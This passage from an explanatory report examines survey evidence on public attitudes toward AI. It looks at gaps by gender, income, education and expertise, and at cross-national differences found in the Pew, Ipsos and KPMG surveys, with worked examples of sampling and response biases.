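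Men and women differ more in their attitudes toward AI than in their use of it. Women are about twice as likely to expect AI to affect them negatively as positively, while men are almost evenly split. Women are also more likely to think AI is advancing too quickly (68%, compared with 58% of men). In the healthcare survey, 65% of women and 54% of men said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, according to Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*.

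Could women be less positive because they know less about AI or use it less? Pew's figures suggest that this is only a small part of the reason. The share who had heard or read a lot about AI was 14 points higher among men. People who had heard a lot were 12 points more likely than those who had heard a little to expect a positive effect on themselves. If familiarity worked the same way for both sexes, it would account for

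$$0.14 \times 12 = 1.7 \text{ points}$$

of the 12-point gap between men and women on that question.

Frequency of use can't explain the whole gap either. Similar proportions of men and women are non-users, occasional users and daily users, and the share of daily users differs by only 7 points. Even if every daily user expected AI to help them and nobody else did, the gap would be 7 points, not 12. So some of the gap must exist between men and women who use chatbots about equally often.

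Pew has found a similar gap among teenagers and among AI experts, so expertise evidently doesn't remove it. Differences in how people weigh risks could explain why the gap appears in such different groups, but testing this would require a survey that measures attitudes to both risk and AI.

### Do income and education matter?

The income divide is one of the largest, particularly in healthcare. In Yam and colleagues' survey, 55% of upper-income adults thought AI would improve patients' health and 26% thought it would worsen it. Among lower-income adults, 25% expected improvement and 41% expected harm. Upper-income adults were also more open to AI for all eight healthcare tasks on Pew's list, including routine ones. For example, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI handling prescription refills, with or without human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

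The difference by education is in the same direction but looks smaller. Pasquini reports that 41% of people with a postgraduate degree and 34% of other college graduates would be comfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 30% of all adults.

In the surveys from before 2020 that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues review, people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs were already more likely to believe that AI would benefit society and the economy. This division has not reversed, unlike those by age and party. People in these groups may expect to gain from AI themselves. Lower-income patients might also have good reason to suspect that AI will replace a doctor's attention instead of adding to it, though none of these surveys asked about that.

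Occupation may now matter less, at least for predictions about jobs. In the older surveys, blue-collar workers were more likely than others to expect AI to reduce employment. By March 2026, Quinnipiac found almost no difference, with large majorities of both white-collar and blue-collar workers expecting fewer jobs. Chatbots can write and program but can't do manual work, so office workers no longer have reason to think of automation as a problem only for factories.

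### Which differences remain when the others are held constant?

Groups overlap, so a difference between two of them may really be due to something else. Take 100 graduates, 60 of whom have high incomes, and 100 non-graduates, 20 of whom do. Suppose that half of all high earners like AI, as do a quarter of everyone else, and that education makes no difference. The shares who like AI are then

$$0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 25 = 40\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 50 + 0.8 \times 25 = 30\%$$

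for graduates and non-graduates. A poll would show a 10-point gap by education, but it would vanish if we compared graduates and non-graduates with similar incomes.

Regression makes that kind of comparison for many characteristics at once. A simple version is

$$\text{support} = a + b_1(\text{woman}) + b_2(\text{under 30}) + b_3(\text{upper income}) + \dots$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient $b_1$ estimates the difference in support between a woman and a man who are alike in everything else in the equation. If it is −5 on a 100-point scale, her expected score is 5 points lower than his. This doesn't mean that being a woman causes the difference, because the equation may leave out something that matters, such as the kind of work people do.

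Pew Research Center made such an adjustment for Asian Americans, who are both more likely to use chatbots and more positive about AI than White, Black or Hispanic Americans. The pattern persists after accounting for gender, age, income and education, so Asian Americans' incomes or schooling can't be the whole explanation. (The results represent only Asian adults who speak English.)

A rough calculation gives a similar answer for party and gender. More women than men are Democrats. If women made up 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, the 7-point gap between women and men in expecting harm to society would account for only $0.10 \times 7 = 0.7$ points of the 6-point gap between the parties. If 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans were under 30, the greater pessimism of that age group would account for about one more point, so most of the party gap would remain.

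O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for reasons behind such differences. In spring 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults from an opt-in panel about AI in general and six uses, including medical diagnosis, predictive policing and weapons. Besides demographics, they measured four broad outlooks with four questions each: individualism (a preference for people looking after themselves without interference), egalitarianism (a preference for greater equality between groups), aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism (distrust of new technology and the people behind it).

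They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions estimated together. In their model, demographics and outlooks influence how much people think AI will benefit them and society, and all of these influence support for using and regulating AI. An outlook can therefore affect support directly or through perceived benefit. Suppose that one step up in techno-scepticism lowers perceived benefit by 0.5 steps, and each step of perceived benefit raises support by 0.6. The indirect effect is then $-0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.3$. If there is also a direct effect of −0.2, the total is −0.5. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

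To test whether the four outlooks help explain opinions of AI, the researchers also fitted a version of the model in which the outlooks have no effect. They conclude that all four are important influences on attitudes to AI. Perceived benefit affected support for using AI but not support for governing it. Someone who comes to find AI more useful may therefore want more of it without wanting fewer rules, which would fit the many daily users who still favour regulation.

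The model assumes the direction of these influences and can't prove it. The researchers think people's views of AI are unlikely to change their basic values, which was a reasonable assumption in 2021, when most people seldom thought about AI. It is less safe now, particularly for techno-scepticism, because a bad experience with a chatbot or a year of reading about layoffs could make someone more sceptical of technology in general. The survey also predates the reversals by age and party, so its findings about those groups may no longer hold.

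### Are experts and the public judging the same thing?

Experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. In the comparison that Second Raven discusses, 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on jobs. That 50-point gap is much larger than any gap between groups of the public in Pew's February survey.

Demographics explain part of the gap. AI professionals are better educated than the public, earn more and are overwhelmingly male, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note, and each of these characteristics is associated with a more positive view. But the effect is limited. In Pew's February survey, 22% of men and 11% of women expected AI to be good for society, so even if nine-tenths of the public were men, the overall figure would rise only from 16% to about 21%.

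Experts may also understand the question differently from the public. "A positive impact on jobs" could mean that there will be more jobs or that people will do their jobs better. McClain and Park report that just 5% of Americans expected AI to create more jobs, both in 2024 and in 2026, so most of the 23% of the public who expected a positive impact must have had something else in mind, such as easier or more interesting work. The 73% of experts who expected a positive impact could mean the same thing and still agree with the public that jobs will disappear.

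O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reduced this problem by asking both groups about the same six uses of AI. Their second sample was 425 students finishing a graduate AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech, almost all of whom had worked in computing or another technical field. The students supported using AI more than the public did, but they were not more supportive of regulating it, and their views were more nuanced. The difference remained when the uses were specified, so it can't be due only to what people picture when they hear "AI". But these were students of AI rather than leading researchers, and people who pay for a degree in a subject presumably have a favourable view of it.

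Knowing more about AI could make people more positive if the technology is better than outsiders believe. People could also become experts because they like AI, or come to see fewer dangers in it because they make a living from it. Research on other technologies has often found that people with technical experience see less risk, especially from technology in their own field. We can't tell from that pattern who is right, because experts may both know more and have more reason to be optimistic.

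Among the general public, greater familiarity with AI does not seem to remove people's fears. In Pew's February survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect it to be good for society (20% compared with 13%), but almost as likely to expect it to be bad (39% compared with 41%). The main difference was that fewer of them were unsure. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to using it, so the experts' optimism can't simply reflect a general tendency for enthusiasm to rise with knowledge.

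Researchers could compare experts and the public more fairly by asking both for predictions specific enough to check, such as the unemployment rate in 2030 or the share of diagnoses that doctors will make with AI's help. If the two groups gave similar forecasts but still disagreed about whether AI is good for society, the disagreement would be about values or about who gains. If their forecasts differed, researchers could eventually see which group was more accurate.

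## Why do attitudes differ between countries?

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that the share of people who were mainly worried about AI ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. Surveys with very different methods find that people in English-speaking countries are among the most worried and people in several Asian countries are among the least. Other differences between countries depend largely on who took part and how many people gave no answer. Trust in government may explain some of the remaining differences, but national income explains little.

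Few studies are designed to explain differences between countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Of these, 28% covered the United States and only 10% compared several countries.

### What do the main surveys find?

Pew's survey is the best for comparing countries, because it used random samples and asked everyone its question about excitement and concern. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, explain that interviewers phoned people in 13 countries and met them in person in 10, while Australians and Americans answered through random panels. The table averages the results by region, counting each country equally:

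| Countries | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, Canada, UK, US | 46% | 42% | 11% | 1% |
| Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 41% | 42% | 12% | 6% |
| Nine EU countries | 37% | 44% | 16% | 2% |
| Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | 28% | 40% | 18% | 13% |
| India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea | 24% | 51% | 17% | 8% |
| Israel, Turkey | 24% | 35% | 24% | 18% |

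The four Asian countries were much less concerned than the European ones but hardly more excited, because more people there chose the middle answer. Excited people outnumbered concerned ones only in Israel and South Korea. With about 1,200 people per country, chance alone can produce a 4-point gap between two countries, so small differences in rank mean little.

For the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them excited and, separately, whether they made them nervous. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons were nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and only 29% were excited. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that people in the United States, Canada and Australia were also more nervous and less excited than people in most other countries. Americans were the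 most likely of any nationality surveyed to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

Australia also stands out in a third survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Across all countries, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, although 83% expected AI to bring a wide range of benefits, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any country, according to University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Media and Events*.

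Special Eurobarometer 554, a 2024 survey of the European Union, focused on AI at work (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026, *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*). Across the EU, 43% were positive about using AI to gather extra information on job applicants and 50% were negative, according to *Beyond Positive Response Rates*. Support was higher in Sweden and lower in France. Sweden also had the largest share of people excited about AI among the nine EU countries in Pew's survey, at 22%, so Swedes seem fairly open to AI on both measures.

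Pew's survey didn't include China, but Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons. Some people in China may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, so positive answers there could partly reflect caution.

### Which countries change places?

Indonesians appear enthusiastic about AI in some surveys but close to average in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several international surveys, calls Southeast Asian countries consistently the most optimistic. Yet in Pew's survey, 32% of Indonesians were mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited, close to the 25-country medians of 34% and 16%.

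Brazil doesn't fit the usual pattern of more favorable attitudes in emerging economies. The University of Melbourne and KPMG describe these economies as leading the way in trust in AI, but 48% of Brazilians told Pew they were mainly concerned and only 10% were mainly excited, almost the same as in the United States. The surveys don't strictly contradict each other, because people can trust AI systems without being excited about their spread, but attitudes still vary a great deal among the countries grouped as "emerging economies".

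Different sampling methods may explain part of the difference in Indonesia's ranking between surveys. The Ipsos and Melbourne surveys rely mainly on online panels, which in less connected countries overrepresent people who are urban, educated and well off. Pew interviewed Indonesians in person, and 43% of respondents had heard nothing at all about AI. An online panel would presumably include few such people.

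Heavy internet users feel better about AI than other people do. In Greece, Pew found that 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52% of those online less often. A survey that reached only the first group would make Greece look like one of the least worried countries, when it is one of the most worried.

People who don't answer can also affect a country's rank. In India, 26% gave no answer to Pew's question about excitement and concern. If we leave them out, the share who were mainly concerned rises from 19% to

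$$\frac{19}{100-26} = 26\%$$

which is close to Japan's 28% and Germany's 29%. India's low figure therefore partly reflects how many people had no opinion to give.

### What can a small volunteer sample show?

A survey from Saudi Arabia is an extreme case of the sampling problem. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93% of 330 Saudis used generative AI. The paper calls the survey national, but participants volunteered by following a link on WhatsApp, LinkedIn or X, or by scanning a brochure code at public venues in Riyadh. About 65% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 45% were students, and 27% had studied information and communications technology.

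The main problem is that people who use generative AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. The sample contained 306 users and 24 non-users, or 12.75 users for every non-user. If $u$ is the true share of users and a user was $k$ times as likely as a non-user to take part, then

$$\frac{u}{1-u} \times k = 12.75$$

To produce the survey's result, users would have to be about 4 times as likely as non-users to take part if 75% of Saudis used generative AI, or about 13 times as likely if only half did. The survey data fit both cases, so they can't show that Saudis use generative AI more than Americans do.

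A volunteer sample is more informative when the direction of its bias is clear. In this Saudi sample, 39% rated their technical understanding of generative AI as low or very low. People who used the tools more often also rated their overall awareness higher, and the sample very probably overrepresented users, so the share of all Saudis with a weak grasp of the technology is probably above 39%. Volunteers' open-ended answers can also suggest questions for a larger survey, such as whether people want tools designed for Arabic first, as some participants did.

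### Does a question mean the same thing everywhere?

The habit of agreeing with any statement is more common in some countries than in others. It could make a country look both more excited and more nervous in the Ipsos survey. Suppose a share $a$ of the population agrees with everything, while among everyone else a share $e$ is excited and a share $n$ is nervous. The survey would then find a difference between excitement and nervousness of

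$$[a + (1-a)e] - [a + (1-a)n] = (1-a)(e-n)$$

With $a = 20\%$, $e = 60\%$ and $n = 40\%$, the survey would report 68% excited and 52% nervous. Both figures are too high, but excitement still leads, by 16 points instead of 20. It is therefore safer to compare the gap between the two figures than to compare excitement alone. In Britain, nervousness leads by 33 points, and this habit can't create such a lead where people are really more excited.

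Pew asked people to choose between answers rather than agree with a statement, so a tendency to agree can't easily explain its results. A preference for moderate answers might explain them, since 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese people chose the middle option. But even among people who took a side, 58% were excited in South Korea, compared with 36% in Japan and 17% in the United States.

Translation also makes countries harder to compare. The French word *concerné*, for instance, means "affected", so a translator might render "concerned" as *inquiet*, which is closer to "worried". People may also picture different machines when they read their own language's term for "artificial intelligence". Researchers can test whether a translated set of questions still measures the same attitude, but they have much less to check in a single poll question. *GAAIS-J* ran such a test on a Japanese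 version of a scale of attitudes to AI.

Comparing countries that share a language avoids most of this problem. Concern was 39% in both Spain and Argentina and 35% in Mexico, but it was 11 points higher in the United States than in Britain. Translation can't explain that gap, but the interview method might explain some of it. Britons spoke to an interviewer by phone, while most Americans answered online, where people often give more negative answers. Concern was also higher in Australia (49%), where people were surveyed through a panel, than in Canada (45%), where they were surveyed by phone, which fits this explanation. But Italians also answered by phone, and they were as concerned as Americans.

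### Do populations differ, or do people?

Two countries can have different average attitudes toward AI just because their populations contain different mixes of people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of support for military AI in nine countries, hypothesizes that this explains most national differences, rather than people in each country reasoning differently about AI.

Age is an obvious candidate, because older people are more often worried about AI in most countries and some populations are much older than others. Pew's figures for people of similar ages show that this can't be the main explanation. These are the shares who were mainly concerned:

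| Country | Ages 18–34 | Ages 50+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 47% | 54% |
| Australia | 42% | 57% |
| Canada | 36% | 51% |
| Italy | 34% | 58% |
| Brazil | 32% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 46% |
| Germany | 20% | 35% |
| Greece | 18% | 59% |
| Japan | 14% | 38% |

Age does not explain the national differences, since young Americans were more than three times as likely as young Japanese people to be mainly concerned. The table also shows that the English-speaking pattern is strongest among young adults. Americans aged 50 and over were slightly less concerned than Brazilians, Greeks and Italians of that age, but young Americans and Australians were much more concerned than young people elsewhere. An explanation for worry in the United States therefore has to account for young people in particular.

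### Are people in poorer countries more hopeful?

People in poorer or fast-growing countries may welcome AI as a way to catch up, while people in rich countries may see more to lose. Some evidence supports this. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* describes a study of people from 48 countries who imagined having an AI as their direct superior. Those from less developed countries had fewer negative attitudes to the idea. People from East Asia were mostly trusting, while Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral.

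Pew's random samples give much less support to the belief that people in poorer countries are keener on AI. On average, 36% of people in its 16 high-income countries were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 32% in its nine middle-income countries. But 12% of people in the middle-income countries gave no answer, compared with 3% in the high-income ones. Among those who did answer, 37% in the high-income group and 36% in the middle-income group were mainly concerned. Of all respondents, 16% in each group were mainly excited. The belief may therefore be due in large part to surveys that reach only the more connected people in poorer countries.

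Expectations about the economy might matter more than income. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which Ipsos wrote about its 2025 survey, links excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Excitement could also shape that outlook, because people who are excited about AI are likely to expect it to help the economy. The link does fit the United States, one of the world's richest countries, where people are unusually likely to expect economic harm from AI.

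### Does trust in government make people less worried?

Pew also asked how much people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share who trusted it ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more trusting than those who were mainly concerned.

The same pattern appears between countries, though it is weaker. Countries where more people trust their own country to regulate AI tend to have fewer people who are mainly concerned about it. In Pew's published figures for all 25 countries, the correlation between the two is −0.51, so trust accounts for about a quarter of the variation in concern. Without India, the correlation is −0.42.

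Australia and Canada are clear exceptions. About 65% of people in Australia, Canada and South Africa trusted their country to regulate AI, but the share who were mainly concerned about AI was 15 to 19 points higher in Australia and Canada than in South Africa. Japan is an exception in the other direction, with 41% trusting their country to regulate AI and only 28% mainly concerned. *Beyond the machine* reports online surveys from November 2024 in which Japanese respondents trusted AI more than British respondents did, with averages of 3.41 and 2.48 on a seven-point scale. Yet in Pew's survey, Britons were more likely than Japanese people to trust their own country to regulate AI.

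The question about regulation probably also measures trust in the government generally. Only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard even a little about AI, but 89% trusted their country to regulate it. So at least 43% trusted their country to regulate something they didn't say they had heard of, and they may have been expressing confidence in their government.

Distrust of institutions might sometimes make AI more attractive. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) suggests that people may welcome AI either because they trust institutions to manage it or because they distrust officials and see a machine as a fairer substitute. The second reason could apply where corruption is common, and it would weaken any overall link between trust and approval. The paper's data can't show whether either reason applies, because the survey didn't ask people whether they wanted AI to replace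 an institution.

### Do some societies like new technology more?

People's experience of earlier technology could affect what they expect from AI. Someone whose first bank account was on a mobile phone may have better memories of technical change than someone whose factory closed. The closest measure of this experience in these surveys is general optimism about science and technology.

Flanders and Nungsari analysed provisional data from the World Values Survey, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. They used statistical models to see which other answers best predicted a favourable view. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the strongest in every country. The link is fairly unsurprising, since AI is a new technology, and it doesn't show that optimism about science causes approval of AI.

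Optimism about science explains differences between people better than differences between countries. The researchers sorted the countries into three groups by their values. The most religious and traditional group had the highest approval of AI but was not especially optimistic about science. The link between approval of AI and optimism about science was strongest in the most secular group, which put more weight on personal freedom. People in different countries can apparently hold similar opinions of AI for different reasons.

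The researchers also sorted people into 11 types by their values, without using their opinions of AI. The share who viewed AI favourably ranged only from 49% to 62% across the types. Most disagreement about AI was between people of the same type, so a person's broad values are a fairly poor predictor of whether they approve of it.

Popular explanations for attitudes in particular countries need similar caution. Writers often attribute Japan's acceptance of AI to animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, and to friendly robots in the media. *GAAIS-J* notes that early studies found cultural differences in attitudes to robots, but later work suggested that cultures were more alike than researchers had assumed.

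### Is it the news, or fear for jobs?

News coverage could explain why English-speaking countries have similar attitudes, since their citizens can read the same articles and arguments online. None of these surveys compares coverage between countries, but Pew asked how much people had heard or read about AI. People in richer countries were much more likely to have heard a lot, and the correlation between awareness and income per person was 0.81.

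Awareness of AI has no simple link with worry, though. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. Yet in Pew's figures, countries where a larger share of people had heard a lot also tended to have a larger share who were mainly concerned. That correlation is 0.36, which is weak enough to be chance. Japan and France had the highest awareness, but people there weren't especially worried. What people hear about AI may matter more than how much they hear, but the survey didn't ask what they had heard.

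Many people expect AI to reduce employment, even where overall concern is low. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce employment and 24% expected it to create jobs. The researchers describe their findings as similar in all three countries. A few months later, Pew found that 50% of people in both the United States and Italy were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 29% in Germany. Expectations of job losses therefore don't seem to explain why Germans were less concerned.

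People may care less about how many jobs disappear than about what happens to those who lose them. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* cites a study in which Japanese participants were less afraid than Swedish ones of losing their jobs to AI. It suggests this may be because Japanese employers are reluctant to replace workers with AI. But that security doesn't seem to make Japanese people more enthusiastic about AI. In Pew's survey, concern was about equally common in the two countries, and Swedes were slightly more likely to be excited.
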